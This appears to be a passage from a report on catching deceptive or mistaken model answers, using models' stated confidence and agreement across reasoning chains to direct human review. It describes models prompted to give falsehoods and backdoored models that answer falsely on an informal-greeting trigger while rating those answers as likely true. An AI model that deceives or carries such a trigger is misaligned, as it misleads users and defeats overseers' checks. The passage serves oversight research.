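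Stated confidence may reveal some deception that agreement misses. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate separately how likely their answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. Models often said they could firmly defend a deceptive answer but rated it as unlikely to be true. A low rating for truth identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested falsehoods and up to 0.89 when it didn't.

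However, this works only if the model reports its uncertainty. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a harmless trigger, such as an informal greeting, appeared in the prompt. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. A high rating is therefore not evidence of honesty, although a low one is still a useful warning.

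These estimates are worth using because ordinary mistakes are common and a few extra chains often cost much less than a human review. Even when half of the errors in the budget example were wrong answers that the chains agreed on, ranking by agreement sent reviewers 30 errors, twice as many as a random choice. Part of the review budget should still go to random audits, which can catch an error that the chains consistently repeat, provided the reviewer can establish the truth. A reviewer should also check any answer that could do serious harm if it were misleading, whatever its score.
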